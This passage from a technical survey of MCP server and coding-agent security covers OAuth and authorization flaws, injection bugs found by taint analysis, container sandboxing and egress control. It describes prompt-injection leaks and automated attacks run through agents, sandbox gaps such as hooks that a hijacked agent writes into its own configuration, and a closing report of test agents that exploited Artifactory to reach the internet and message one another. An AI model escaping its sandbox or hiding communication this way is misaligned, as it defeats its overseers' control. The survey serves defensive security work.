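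| Accepts a client ID that nobody registered | 12 |
| Requires PKCE from the client but doesn't use it with the service behind the server | 12 |
| Trusts a redirect URI that an attacker can alter during login | 7 |
| Accepts the same authorization code twice | 6 |
| Omits the random value that links a response to its request, or makes it predictable | 3 |

The paper gives a total of 325 flaws, although its counts for the nine types add up to 335.

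These results don't describe remote servers in general. The most common flaw concerns dynamic registration, and the researchers tested only servers that offer it. They also had to exclude servers with strict company controls, which may well be better protected in other ways. Both search engines miss servers behind firewalls and some content delivery networks. Duplicates also affect the larger survey. They made up about a third of the 1,118 servers that the researchers examined by hand, so the 40.55% is probably a share of addresses rather than of separate services.

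The flaws also differ in severity. Open registration gives an attacker a client ID, but the attacker still has to get a user to click a link and complete the login. That becomes much easier if the consent page hides the redirect URI, as it did on 72 of the servers. One server accepted an altered redirect URI and didn't require PKCE, so an attacker who lured a user into logging in could have obtained a working token for that user's documents and projects. The researchers did not take over real accounts, and their reports led to nine entries in the public CVE list of vulnerabilities.

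OAuth was hard to implement well before MCP. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier study, OAuch, in which 97 of 100 ordinary OAuth providers left at least one known threat unaddressed. It is therefore less surprising that every tested server had some flaw. The 81 servers with weak PKCE are more worrying, because MCP clients often run on users' machines, where they can't keep a permanent secret, and PKCE is their main protection against a stolen authorization code.

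### Missing caller checks in server code

In a March 2026 study, Huang and colleagues examined the code of 6,137 open-source projects rather than live servers. They looked for caller binding, which they distinguished from having no authorization and from reusing one stored authorization for every caller.

A server for the messaging service Slack shows the danger of reusing a stored authorization. The server logs in at startup with a powerful token, and any program that can reach it can then read and post messages without stealing the token. Slack receives only valid requests from a legitimate account.

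The researchers' checker, MCPAuthChecker, works in three stages. It first finds where in the code a tool call begins to run, which is hard because developers register tools in many ways. It then follows each path from there to a sensitive operation, such as running a command or reading a file, and looks for an authorization check that applies to that call. If the code contains a check but its effect is unclear, the checker starts the server, makes the call and observes whether it succeeds.

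In a test on 100 projects, the checker's authorization analysis missed 7.7% of cases in Python and 9.9% in JavaScript and TypeScript, with false alarm rates of 4.2% and 4.8%. The checker classified 46.4% of servers, or 2,846, as insecure. The paper's detailed results list 2,554 as secure, which leaves 737 in neither group. About 53% of the servers with a verdict were insecure.

Only 34.8% of popular projects, those with more than 1,000 GitHub stars, were secure, compared with 48.1% of projects with 50 or fewer.

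The finding matters only if someone other than the intended user can reach the server. Huang and colleagues assume an attacker who can call the server remotely after the user has authorised it. An attacker can't do this to a single-user server that runs over stdio unless they already control the client or the machine. Under the specification, stdio servers should take their credentials from the environment instead of using OAuth, so a local server can comply with the specification without checking who is calling. The checker tests stdio servers behind a proxy that accepts calls in a uniform way, and that proxy may be absent in normal use.

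The 46.4% therefore measures the share of projects that would be unsafe if other callers could reach them. That can happen when a developer moves a local server to a shared machine or opens it to the network for colleagues. A separate look at 87 popular projects gives a better idea of immediate danger. In 8 of them, authentication problems could have let an attacker run commands on the server remotely.

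The fix that Huang and colleagues propose no longer fits the protocol. It creates a session when the client sends an `initialize` request and ties later calls to that session, but the July revision removed both the request and the session. Their sample code also compares the stored identity with a name that the client supplies, so a hostile client could pass the check by supplying the right name. A server that follows the July revision should take the caller's identity from the verified token on every request, unless a gateway in front of it does this for all servers.

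### A valid token and an unwanted call

Even a server that makes all these checks can carry out a call the user never wanted. Suppose the stranger's issue leads the worker to quote a private file in a public comment. The call passes the checks because the token comes from the right authorization server, is meant for the repository server, and belongs to the maintainer, who agreed that the agent could read private code and post comments.

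Dissanayaka makes the same point about OAuth in general. The user consents once, and the agent may then make hundreds of calls that the user did not foresee. A valid grant shows that the user gave permission, but it does not show whether the agent should have tried to make a particular call.

Requesting scopes one at a time helps a little, because the maintainer sees a new consent page when the agent first tries to post a comment. But the page describes a type of action, and doesn't have to show the comment's text or that a stranger's issue prompted it. If the maintainer agrees because fixing the bug requires a comment, the same token will also permit the next comment.

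## Flaws in the code of tool wrappers

A call that the maintainer wanted, made with a valid token, can still do damage if the server's code mishandles an argument. An MCP server is one kind of tool wrapper, a program that receives a structured request and performs it on a file system, database or service. Such programs had these flaws long before language models existed, but in an agent pipeline the arguments come from a model that may have just read a stranger's text.

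### From request to result

Suppose the repository server keeps its issues in a database and offers a tool called `find_issues`, which lists the titles of public issues by a given author. The worker uses it to see whether the stranger has reported similar bugs before. The server handles the call in six steps:

1. It parses the message to find the tool's name and the arguments.
2. It checks the arguments against the tool's schema, which here requires a text of at most 100 characters.
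3. It checks whether the caller may use this tool on this project.
4. It builds a database query from the argument.
5. It runs the query under its own database account.
6. It formats the rows and returns them, and the host adds them to the model's context.

Software libraries often handle the second step. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025), which covers 8,060 servers, found that Python and TypeScript servers rely on such libraries, while Go and Rust developers write the checks by hand.

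Huang and colleagues found that many servers skip the third step. Other servers only hide a tool from users who shouldn't have it. PortSwigger's *MCP server vulnerabilities* warns that those users may still be able to call the tool, because an MCP server is a web API that accepts requests from any client able to send them.

As with the repository host, all requests reach the database under the server's account, so the database cannot detect a mistake in the third or fourth step.

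### A value that fits the schema and breaks the query

A careless developer might build the query by joining pieces of text:

```python
query = ("SELECT title FROM issues "
         "WHERE is_public = 1 AND author = '" + author + "'")
db.execute(query)
```

The name O'Brien is a text of seven characters, so it satisfies the schema. The server then sends the database this query:

```sql
SELECT title FROM issues
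WHERE is_public = 1 AND author = 'O'Brien'
```

The apostrophe in the name closes the quotation, so the database takes O as the author's name, tries to parse the rest as SQL, and returns an error. This error is harmless, but an attacker could put valid SQL after the apostrophe, for example to remove the restriction to public issues.

A stricter schema could forbid apostrophes, but then nobody could look up O'Brien. A schema also can't easily anticipate every program that will read the value later, since a character that means nothing to a database may be a command separator in a shell. A parameterised query solves the problem in this case:

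```python
db.execute("SELECT title FROM issues "
           "WHERE is_public = 1 AND author = ?", (author,))
```

The database now searches for O'Brien.

### Following untrusted values through the code

Taint analysis searches a program for mistakes like the one in the first version of `find_issues`. It marks every value that an outsider may control as tainted and follows those values through assignments and function calls. A place where such a value enters the program is a source, an operation that could do harm with it is a sink, and a step that makes it safe is a sanitiser. The analysis reports any path from a source to a sink that doesn't pass through a sanitiser.

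In `find_issues`, the source is the `author` argument. The query contains that argument, so the query is tainted too, and it reaches a sink when the server executes it. In the repaired version, the query text is constant and the server passes `author` only as a parameter, so taint analysis reports no flaw.

Most taint analysis is static, meaning it examines the code without running it. It can therefore report a path that no attacker could use, for example because it missed a check elsewhere in the code that blocks the path. It can also miss a real path, which happens easily with MCP servers because a general-purpose analyser may not recognise a function as a tool that receives outside data.

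### Confirming a flaw by attacking the server

*VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses static taint analysis, then an automated attack on a running copy of the server. It checks for three kinds of flaw. In command injection, an argument becomes part of a shell command. In path traversal, an argument leads to a file outside the intended folder. In server-side request forgery (SSRF), an argument makes the server contact an address the attacker chooses, such as an internal service. VIPER-MCP doesn't check for SQL injection, so it would miss the flaw in `find_issues`.

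The static analysis first reports a file and a line. A second pass finds the smallest function that contains the line and uses it to identify the tool an agent would have to call. A language model then writes four differently worded requests meant to make an agent call that tool with a dangerous argument. The agent tries them on a copy of the server that records each call to a dangerous function.

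Another model gives each attempt up to ten points for getting the agent to pick the right tool and up to ten for how far the argument got toward the dangerous function. The system rewords the request if the agent picked the wrong tool, and changes the argument if the tool was right but the argument didn't reach the function.

An attack made through an agent often takes several attempts because agents tend to correct unusual arguments. One server in the study extracted a project number from a web address and used it in a file path without checking that it was a number. When the attack replaced the number with a path, the agent changed it back to a number, and only a later attempt succeeded. These corrections give some accidental protection, but they won't stop an attacker who can keep trying or call the server directly.

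Sun and colleagues scanned 39,884 open-source repositories this way, using GPT-5.4. They found 106 previously unknown flaws, counting each only after an attack had produced a visible effect. By the time they published, 67 had entries in the public CVE list.

In another test, VIPER-MCP checked 130 servers with known flaws and 130 that two experts had judged free of such flaws. It missed 10 of the flawed servers, or 7.7%, and raised no false alarms. The true miss rate is probably higher, because 67 of the flawed servers were included only after VIPER-MCP itself had found their flaws. If it found all of those again, it missed 10 of the other 63, or about 16%. The paper attributes the misses to kinds of flaw that the system doesn't cover yet.

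In a separate experiment on the same 130 flawed servers, the number with a confirmed flaw ranged from 0 to 88, depending on which of five models prepared the attacks and which acted as the agent. Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed almost no flaws when it had to prepare the attacks, because it refused to write them.

### The path back to the model

A tool's output can also be dangerous. *Unsafe by Flow* (Hou, Zhao and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a server for Kubernetes, a system that runs containers on groups of machines. The server can return a program's log to the model, and text in that log can influence a later tool call, so an attacker who can add text to the log may be able to choose an argument that reaches a shell.

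Their analyser, MCP-BiFlow, therefore looks for paths in both directions:

$$I_{op} = R^{f}(S_{req}) \cap R^{b}(K_{op}), \qquad I_{ret} = R^{f}(S_{ext}) \cap R^{b}(K_{ret})$$

On the left, $S_{req}$ stands for the values passed as tool arguments and $K_{op}$ for sensitive operations, such as running a command. On the right, $S_{ext}$ stands for content the server gets from outside and $K_{ret}$ for the results it returns. $R^{f}$ is everything the analysis can reach by following values forward from the sources, and $R^{b}$ is everything it can reach by tracing back from the sinks. The overlap contains the candidate paths. MCP-BiFlow discards those with an effective check along the way and uses a language model to assess the unclear cases.

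One flaw is in a text editor that agents use through MCP. When an agent gives it the path to a folder, the server puts that path into a shell command that lists the files inside. The tool requires an absolute path, meaning one that starts from the top of the file system, but such a path can still contain characters that the shell treats as the start of another command.

Hou and colleagues tested MCP-BiFlow on 32 publicly known flaws, and it found 30. The general-purpose analyser CodeQL found 1 with its default settings, and the best of the four competing tools found 11. The test included no servers without flaws, so it doesn't measure the false-alarm rate.

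In a scan of 15,452 repositories, MCP-BiFlow reported 549 groups of similar paths in 424 servers. Human reviewers confirmed 118 separate paths in 87 servers. The most common reason for rejecting a group in the first review was that the user's input didn't control the address the server contacted.

Of the 118 confirmed paths, 111 lead to code execution, 5 to a database query and 2 to SSRF. None is a case of outside text merely reaching the model. Leaving out such cases seems right, because a search server has to return text that strangers wrote, and its developer can fix an unsafe shell command but can't make the model ignore an instruction in a search result.

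### Three servers in front of databases

In May 2026, the internet company Akamai published a review of about 300 official MCP servers. It described three whose code lacked checks between the agent and a database.

The server for Apache Doris, a database for fast data analysis, verified each user's token, assigned the user a clearance level and validated each query before running it. But the tool took the database name as a separate argument, and the server put that name in front of the query without checking it. The validator also examined only the first part of a query. According to Akamai, anyone with access to a connected client could therefore run any command on the database. The Apache project's advisory, *CVE-2025-66335* (Chen, 2026), rates the flaw as only moderate and lists version 0.6.1 as the fix.

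Parameterised queries alone wouldn't have solved this, because databases generally accept parameters for values but not for the names of databases or tables. The server can instead compare the name with a list of databases the caller may use.

A related flaw in the same server affected queries about how the data is organised. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66336* (2026) explains that the server again inserted the database name directly into the query, then ran it without passing on the caller's authorization, even though the server had that information.

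The server for Apache Pinot, another analytics database, accepted network connections without any login by default. NVD's *CVE-2026-49257 Detail* (2026) describes the server as a confused deputy, because it carried out strangers' requests with its own credentials. OSV's *CVE-2026-49257* (2026) gives the flaw the maximum severity score of 10.

The Pinot server checked that each query began with SELECT, the SQL command for reading data. Akamai points out that a caller could still read any table, and warns of a complete takeover of the database. Read access alone wouldn't normally allow a takeover, but according to NVD, strangers could also use tools that create schemas and change table settings.

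The sources disagree about which versions are affected. Akamai lists versions up to 1.1.0, after which the developer, StarTree, added optional OAuth. NVD lists versions up to 3.0.1, probably because OAuth was off by default. A user who upgraded without changing the settings would have stayed exposed until version 3.1.0.

The last case is a server for Alibaba's managed databases. One of its tools searches descriptions of the tables, and anyone who could reach the server could use that tool without logging in. This flaw is the mildest of the three because it exposes the names and structure of tables but not the records in them. Alibaba classified the report as "not applicable" and left the code unchanged.

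### Testing servers on the public internet

Source code doesn't show how people configure a server when they run it, so Padilla tested live servers for *Exposed by Design* (2026). Four scans in July, using addresses from eleven sources, confirmed 640 production servers. Padilla ran automated attacks on 414 of them and found 68 vulnerabilities solid enough to report to the developers.

One was a document-search server that inserted the user's text into a database query, the same mistake as in `find_issues`. Padilla confirmed the flaw without reading the documents, by sending a value that widened the search and noting that the response grew.

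The evidence for an SSRF flaw in another server is weaker. When Padilla gave it the internal address where cloud machines get their credentials, the reply took 11.9 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for an address that led nowhere. The delay suggests that the server tried to connect. Padilla concludes that it could reach the credentials, but such services normally answer almost at once, so the server may have waited for a reply that never came.

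Of the 414 servers, 380 (91.8%) didn't use OAuth, but Padilla found that some of these required a fixed token or an API key instead. In the third scan, 106 of 464 servers (about 23%) let callers use tools without any credential. That scan covered a different group of servers, so subtracting 23% from 91.8% doesn't give the share that used tokens or keys. Some of the fixed tokens were empty or easy to guess, so the share of servers open in practice may be higher than 23%.

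Padilla blurs this distinction by calling the 91.8% "unauthenticated" in the discussion. According to the paper's ethics section, testing also covered only servers that required no authentication. This statement is hard to reconcile with the tokens and keys, unless it refers only to the opening handshake.

The selection of servers probably raised the figure too. Padilla didn't attack servers that returned an authentication error on the first request, so the tests left out some of the better-protected ones. In the larger survey by Zhou and colleagues, about 70% of servers didn't use OAuth.

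### Why the rates differ so much

In an earlier study, *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance*, Hasan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran a general-purpose code scanner on 1,899 open-source servers and found general vulnerabilities in 7.2% of them. They also used a scanner made for MCP, which reported poisoned tool descriptions at a rate of 5.5%. Only three of the eight kinds of vulnerability they identified overlap with those of traditional software.

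| Study | Sample | What counts as a finding | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hasan and colleagues | 1,899 open-source servers | A report from a general code scanner | 7.2% of servers |
| Hou and colleagues, before review | 15,452 repositories | A possible path found by static analysis | 2.7% of servers |
| Hou and colleagues, after review | The same repositories | A path that reviewers confirmed | 0.6% of servers |
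| Sun and colleagues | 39,884 repositories | An attack with a visible effect | 0.3 flaws per 100 servers |
| Padilla | 414 live servers | A flaw that Padilla checked by hand | 16 flaws per 100 servers |

The two MCP-BiFlow rows show the effect of the detection method most clearly because they cover the same repositories. Manual review reduced the share of servers counted as flawed to about a fifth. A working attack is strong evidence of a flaw, but it is harder to produce than a scanner's report, which is often wrong. The lowest rates are best read as minimums, since a failed attack doesn't show that the code is safe.

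The 7.2% may be too high if the scanner reported flaws that no caller could reach, or too low if it missed many that depend on how MCP servers receive their arguments, as CodeQL did in the test with 32 known flaws.

Sampling also matters, because a search of GitHub brings in experiments that nobody uses, many of which may never touch a shell or a database. Padilla tested only servers that were running and answered requests, and looked for more kinds of flaw than VIPER-MCP does. Even that sample was unstable, with 41.6% of the servers confirmed in the third scan gone three days later.

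### Correct code that allows too much

The flaws in `find_issues` and the text editor are ordinary bugs, because each lets a caller do something the tool was never meant to do. Developers know how to repair them. From their scan, Sun and colleagues describe three common methods:

- **Parameterised calls** apply the idea behind parameterised queries to other programs. For a shell, this means passing a program its arguments as a list instead of building one line of text.
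- **Lists of permitted values** work for things like host names and database names, as long as the list is complete and contains nothing dangerous.
- **Path checks** first work out which file a path really leads to, including any links, and then confirm that the file is in the permitted folder. The check has to come after every change to the path.

They consider parameterised calls the strongest of the three, because the data can't become part of the command. A read-only database account adds protection if these measures fail, since an injected command then can't delete or change anything.

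None of these repairs helps when the tool's purpose is to run whatever it receives. If a server offers a tool called `run_sql`, the argument is supposed to be a command, so there is no surrounding command to separate it from. VIPER-MCP leaves such tools out of its count because running a command is their expected behaviour. Padilla counted 687 tools on the 640 live servers that appeared to offer a shell without requiring authentication. The count relies on the tools' names, descriptions and schemas, and Padilla sent only harmless test commands, so it doesn't show how many would have run an attacker's command.

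Neither a login nor a read-only account restricts an agent misled by a stranger's issue. Even if the server's code works as intended, the worker could still use `run_sql` to read private issues and quote them in public.

The developer has to offer a narrower action instead. The repaired `find_issues` runs one fixed query, and its database account could be limited to public issues so that even a new bug in the query wouldn't expose private ones. However, the developer has to write another tool whenever the agent needs a different kind of query. A narrower action can't replace a coding agent's shell, because the agent has to run the project's tests, which can contain any code. The environment in which the shell runs has to limit what that code can do.

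## What containers isolate and what they leave open

A container limits what the code in the project's tests can reach on the machine. It can't prevent misuse of the folders, tokens and network addresses that the developer deliberately let the code use, and an agent needs some of those to be useful.

### What each part of a container restricts

To open a file or send data over a network, a program has to make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. On Linux, the kernel uses several separate mechanisms to handle requests from processes in a container more strictly than those from other processes.

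Namespaces restrict which parts of the machine are visible to the container's processes. One namespace gives the tests a separate view of the file system with only the folders the developer chose, so the path to the maintainer's SSH key doesn't exist there. Another hides the machine's other running programs. A network namespace gives the container its own network connections, and if the developer adds none, the tests can't contact anything outside the container.

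Resource limits cap the memory, processor time and number of processes that a container's processes can use together. A test that keeps allocating memory then fails without freezing a maintainer's laptop. These limits don't protect secrets, because leaking a password takes hardly any memory.

Linux also divides the powers of the administrator account, root, into separate privileges, such as the ability to change network settings or load code into the kernel. Container software normally removes most of these privileges, so a process running as root inside the container lacks much of root's usual power.

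System-call filters reject requests to the kernel that the program shouldn't need. Every request the kernel accepts runs kernel code that may contain a bug, so blocking obscure requests leaves an attacker fewer bugs to try. The filters are coarse. A filter can forbid attaching a new disk, but it can't allow a program to open one file and not another, because it receives only the memory address of the file's name.

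A developer can use these mechanisms without a full container. On Linux, Claude Code's sandbox for shell commands uses bubblewrap, a small program that sets up namespaces, and can also apply a system-call filter. On macOS, it uses Seatbelt, which is part of the operating system.

### What has to fail before code gets out

All containers on a machine share the kernel that enforces these restrictions, so a serious kernel flaw can defeat every restriction at once. The software that starts containers can also have flaws. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes one in runc, which many agent sandboxes depend on. Before developers patched it, the flaw let a specially made container reach the host's files.

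Other techniques add a layer between the code and the host's kernel. gVisor, an open-source project from Google, adds a second kernel that runs as an ordinary program. It handles most system calls itself and makes only a limited set of requests to the host's kernel. A microVM such as Firecracker runs the code on virtual hardware with its own complete kernel.

WebAssembly is a compact instruction format that started in web browsers. A program compiled to it can compute within its own memory but can't make system calls. The runtime that executes it has to supply a function for each outside action, such as reading a file. The WebAssembly System Interface (WASI) is a standard set of these functions.

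| Boundary | What the code shares with the host | Main cost | What has to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container | The kernel | A short startup delay | The kernel, the container software or a setting |
| gVisor | The kernel, through a second kernel that filters most requests | Slower system calls, and some programs don't work | gVisor's kernel, and usually the host's protections as well |
| MicroVM | The hardware and the software that divides it | Memory and startup time for another kernel, and a machine that supports virtualisation | The virtualisation software or the hardware |
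| WebAssembly | The runtime and the functions it supplies | Developers have to compile or adapt the program | The runtime, or a function that allows too much |

*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (2026) uses its benchmark, SandboxEscapeBench, to test how well models can break out of containers. It reports that the models could find and exploit vulnerabilities that the researchers had added.

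An ordinary container is probably enough for a maintainer who runs the tests of a familiar project. A company that runs strangers' code for many customers on the same machine has a better reason to use microVMs, because one kernel flaw could otherwise expose every customer.

Few real MCP servers come in a form that WebAssembly can run. In *MCP-SandboxScan*, Tan, Hao and colleagues (2026) ran some tools through WASI with only chosen environment variables and one data folder, and with network access denied or mediated by default. But they had few servers they could run this way, so they ran most real MCP servers as ordinary programs. They recommend an operating-system sandbox around untrusted servers of that kind.

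A bad setting can undo any of these boundaries. Docker, a popular container system, receives commands through a local socket, a channel between programs on the same machine. Anthropic warns that a sandboxed program with access to this socket effectively has access to the host. But a coding agent may well need Docker to build the project. One solution is Docker Sandboxes, a microVM product with its own copy of the Docker service, which lets the agent build containers without controlling the host's copy.

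### Where to put the boundary

The developer also has to decide which parts of the pipeline run inside the container. The table shows where credentials, files and network access sit in three common arrangements.

| What the boundary confines | Credentials | Files | Network access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the commands the agent runs | The agent and its MCP servers keep theirs outside, but commands may be able to read credential files | Limits on commands don't apply to the agent's file tools or servers | Limits apply only to commands |
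| The whole agent | The model provider's key and local servers' tokens are inside, unless a proxy outside holds them | The agent, its commands and local servers share the same folders | One set of rules covers everything and has to allow the model provider |
| Each MCP server separately | Each server has only its own | Each server has only the folders it needs | Each server can contact only its own services |

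Claude Code's built-in sandbox confines only commands, as Codex's does. Claude Code's file and web tools follow permission rules. Local MCP servers and hooks (scripts that run automatically at set points) have the user's full access. By default, sandboxed commands can write to the project folder and a temporary folder but can read almost the whole computer, including credential files. Anthropic provides no list of credential files to block, so users have to write their own.

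Some defaults favour convenience. The sandbox is off until the user enables it, and if a required package is missing, Claude Code runs commands outside the sandbox unless it is set to stop. When a command fails in the sandbox, the model can ask to run it again outside. If a rule allows every `curl` command, which transfers data over the network, a failed `curl` command can be retried outside the sandbox without prompting the user. An administrator can turn off these retries for everyone.

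The sandbox also stops commands from changing Claude Code's configuration files, so a malicious test cannot add an MCP server that would later run outside the sandbox.

Running the whole agent in a container or virtual machine isolates its file tools, hooks and local servers. It also limits the damage from flaws in the agent program itself. Rashidi cites two such flaws in Claude Code, both since patched. Before the user had agreed to trust a malicious project, one flaw let the project run code and the other let it send out data such as API keys. A sandbox around shell commands wouldn't necessarily have stopped either, because the agent program runs outside it.

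If the bug-fixing pipeline ran its repository server in the same container as the tests, a malicious test might find the server's access token there. Anthropic avoids this in its cloud sessions, which run in virtual machines, by keeping the user's GitHub token in a proxy outside the machine. The proxy issues limited credentials for use inside it. A developer can also run commands in a second sandbox within the container, although Claude Code needs a weaker sandbox setting to do this in an unprivileged container.

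The boundary can fail later if the agent can change its own configuration. Anthropic's separate sandbox program can confine the whole Claude Code process, but that process needs write access to its configuration folder. Unless the user protects the sensitive files there, a hijacked session could add a hook that runs unconfined the next time the user starts Claude Code normally. On Linux, the program lists the paths to protect when it starts, so the list doesn't cover a repository that the agent downloads later.

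Running each MCP server in its own container limits what a malicious or broken server can reach. It doesn't confine the agent's own shell, and the user can't containerize a server that another company runs remotely.

The bug-fixing pipeline would benefit from running its tests in a container with the public project and no credentials, and its repository server in another container with a token for that project. The search server needs its own key but no files. If the repository server had the maintainer's broad token instead, private code could leak in a search query even if the containers worked perfectly, because the code would pass through the model's context.

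### AgentBound's permissions for MCP servers

*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) applies an idea from Android phones to MCP servers. Each server comes with a policy file that lists the kinds of access it needs, such as reading files or making outgoing connections. When the server starts, the user or the agent's developer specifies details such as which folder the server may read and which address it may contact. AgentBound then runs the server in a Docker container that blocks all other access, with no changes to the server's code.

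To make the system easier to adopt, the researchers used language models to write policies for 296 popular servers from each server's code and documentation. Of these servers, 83.1% needed outgoing network access, 79.6% needed to read environment variables, which often contain keys, and 74.1% needed to read files. Many servers therefore legitimately need all the access that data theft requires, so their safety depends on how narrowly someone defines what each permission covers.

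The paper reports that 80.9% of the generated policies were correct, but this figure covers only some of the 296 servers. The researchers asked the developers of 96 servers to review their policies, and 74% never replied. The percentages given for the rest correspond to 17 acceptances, 4 rejections and 4 unfinished discussions, so 80.9% appears to be 17 acceptances out of 21 verdicts. The developers who replied may also differ from those who didn't.

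The reviewers checked only the general kinds of access, so the result doesn't show whether anyone could choose the right folders and addresses, which matter more for security.

The researchers also wrote policies by hand for 48 servers and compared them with the generated ones. The two agreed on 96.5% of the individual permissions, but a high rate is easy to reach because each policy covers 17 permissions and most servers need only a few. The whole policy matched for 28 of the 48 servers. According to the paper, most errors were missing permissions, which would break part of a server but wouldn't expose anything. But its precision and recall figures suggest that unneeded permissions were more common.

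The researchers first tested AgentBound's security with a server built to steal an SSH key. Without AgentBound, the server stole the key. When AgentBound blocked network access, the server could read the key but not send it. When AgentBound also blocked file access, the server couldn't read the key.

AgentBound stopped two of four malicious or vulnerable servers from one public collection, both of which tried to contact an address their policies didn't allow. It didn't stop an SQL injection, because the server was supposed to use the database. It also missed a poisoned tool description containing instructions for the model to redirect cryptocurrency payments made through another server, since that other server was allowed to make payments. In a second collection of ten deliberately vulnerable servers, it blocked all the attacks in six, none in three, and some in one.

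A tester who knew the experiment's purpose approved the permissions in these tests. An ordinary user who accepts whatever address a server requests would lose much of the protection.

AgentBound's containers added about 90 to 430 milliseconds to a server's startup and, on average, less than a millisecond to each operation. This is a small delay for a server that runs for a whole session. IsolateGPT, another research design, separates an agent's third-party apps and lets them interact only through interfaces with defined permissions. Rashidi reports that IsolateGPT adds less than 30% overhead on most of the tested queries. The two sets of figures aren't comparable, because AgentBound's are for single server operations and IsolateGPT's are for queries to the whole system.

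Published work also doesn't show whether isolation or access control stops more attacks. Rashidi reviewed five papers on isolation and six on access control, and none compared its design with one of the other kind on a shared benchmark.

### Testing what a server returns

A policy limits what a server can do but doesn't show what it does with its access. MCP-SandboxScan, called SandScope in the paper's current text, tries to detect this by running the server. It puts unique marker values in environment variables, files and tool arguments, then calls the tools and searches their output for those values. If a marker from an environment variable appears in a result, the server can pass a secret stored there to the model.

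Tan and colleagues tested the scanner on 30 small programs with known behaviour. It correctly flagged 16, correctly passed 12 and missed 2, with no false alarms. The two missed programs imitated malware that contacts its operator, and neither put its data where the scanner looks. The scanner can recognise a marker after simple changes, such as a different text encoding, but not after encryption or when the server summarises it.

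Real servers were harder to run. Of 100 popular MCP-related projects, the researchers could prepare 91 for testing, but only 35 completed a first scan. Most of the others failed to build or start. In a second scan with more varied calls, 33 of the 35 ran again, and 12 of those returned at least one marker.

Not all of these 12 projects are vulnerable. One returned a marked environment variable, which could expose a real key. Another repeated an invalid argument in its error message, which is normal behaviour.

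The researchers also compared each project's tool descriptions with its network activity. Four of the 33 projects tried to use the network or showed signs of doing so, though their descriptions didn't suggest it. In one case, a tool for desktop settings tried to contact an outside site, and the sandbox blocked the connection. A developer who wrote a server's network rules from its tool descriptions alone would have missed this activity.

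### Harm through permitted channels

Even when the container works correctly, the code inside can misuse the access the developer has given it, most commonly to the project folder. The tests may run in a container that can write to that folder so that the worker's edits reach the maintainer. A malicious test can then change a build script there, which runs with the maintainer's full access the next time they build the project outside the container.

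Claude Code blocks commands from writing to some of the places where this is easiest, including shell startup files and the scripts that the version-control program Git runs automatically. It can't block changes to the source code, because the agent's job is to edit it. The developer can give the container a disposable copy of the project and have the maintainer review the changes before accepting them.

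A token is harder to protect because it grants access to services outside the container. Claude Code can mask a token by giving commands a placeholder, which a proxy outside the sandbox replaces with the real token only in requests to hosts that the user allows. A malicious test then can't steal the token for later, but it can still use it while it runs, because the proxy adds the real token to a request to delete a branch as it would to a harmless one. A masked token should therefore still have few permissions.

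Masking also depends on careful configuration. If the user doesn't specify which hosts should receive a token, the proxy sends it to any allowed host that gets a request containing the placeholder. The user can supply a pattern to mask a token inside a longer file, but if the pattern matches nothing, Claude Code by default lets commands read the original file.

The container restricts the processes running inside it, but not requests that the agent application passes to a tool wrapper elsewhere. For example, a file-writing tool on an unsandboxed local server can change any file that the user can change.

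### Controlling outgoing traffic

Egress control limits which outside addresses a program may contact. The simplest rule is to allow none. For tests, the maintainer can often block all access by installing the packages first and then cutting off the network.

If commands need some network access, a proxy can check each connection. Anthropic explains how Claude Code does this on Linux:

1. The sandbox starts the command in a network namespace with no connection to the user's network.
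2. The command sends its request to a proxy that runs outside the sandbox.
3. The proxy compares the requested hostname with lists of allowed and forbidden domains. The allowed list starts empty.
4. If the host isn't on either list, Claude Code asks the user, refuses the connection or has a separate model decide, depending on the settings. In the mode that skips permission prompts, it allows the connection unless the user has enabled a strict list.
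5. The proxy looks up the host's address and refuses the connection if the name leads only to the local machine or to certain internal addresses, such as the one where cloud machines get their credentials.

The separate namespace makes the proxy's checks enforceable, because a program that ignores the proxy can't connect. Some legitimate tools stop working as a result, including most database clients. Users can run such a tool outside the sandbox, but then it has no limits on its network or file access.

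The proxy relies on the hostname the command gives it. It doesn't decrypt the traffic by default, so it can't check whether the encrypted request is for the same site. Anthropic warns that code in the sandbox may be able to use this gap to reach a host that isn't on the allowlist.

AgentBound instead looks up the allowed hostnames when a server starts and permits connections only to the resulting IP addresses. A server can't get around this rule by giving a false hostname, but if several sites share an allowed address, it can reach all of them. If an allowed site moves to a new address while the server is running, the server could lose access to it. AgentBound applies its network rules only after installing the server's package, so a malicious package could run code during installation without those restrictions.

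Even a perfect check of the destination leaves a larger problem, because an allowed service may accept data from anyone. Suppose the tests need to download a file from GitHub, so the maintainer allows github.com. An attacker with a GitHub account could include their own token in a malicious test, which would use it to upload private code to the attacker's repository. The rule limits which service can receive data, but not which account. Removing the maintainer's token from the container wouldn't prevent this leak.

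A program can send data even to a site that offers only downloads, by putting the data in the address of a file it requests. To retrieve the data, the attacker would then need some way to read the site's records.

A stricter proxy can decrypt each request and check what it does before deciding whether to let it through. For example, it can allow downloads from one named repository and refuse uploads. The developer has to write and maintain the proxy's rules, and every tool in the sandbox has to accept its certificate. Claude Code lets users supply such a proxy, but Claude Code's own domain lists and prompts don't apply to traffic that goes through it. Claude Code also has an experimental decryption feature, which masks credentials but doesn't filter content.

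Keeping private data out of the container is more reliable than limiting which addresses the container can reach. If the tests run with only the public project and no credentials, a malicious test has little to leak. Private data can rarely be kept from the agent itself. Anthropic notes that the user's prompts and the files Claude reads go to the model provider whether or not the agent runs in a sandbox.

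### Test environments that reached real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that agents under test had gained access to other organisations' systems. In both cases, the testers had assumed the agents couldn't reach the internet.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the company's agents ran in isolated virtual computers in the cloud. OpenAI had turned off internet access for many of them and meant most of them to work separately. The agents could install software packages through an internal service called Artifactory, which had internet access so that it could download the packages. They exploited flaws in Artifactory to make it send other requests for them, and they also used it to leave messages for one another.

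Artifactory was a confused deputy, and it connected the sandboxes both to the internet and to each other. Giving each agent its own kernel couldn't have closed these paths, because the agents were allowed to contact Artifactory.

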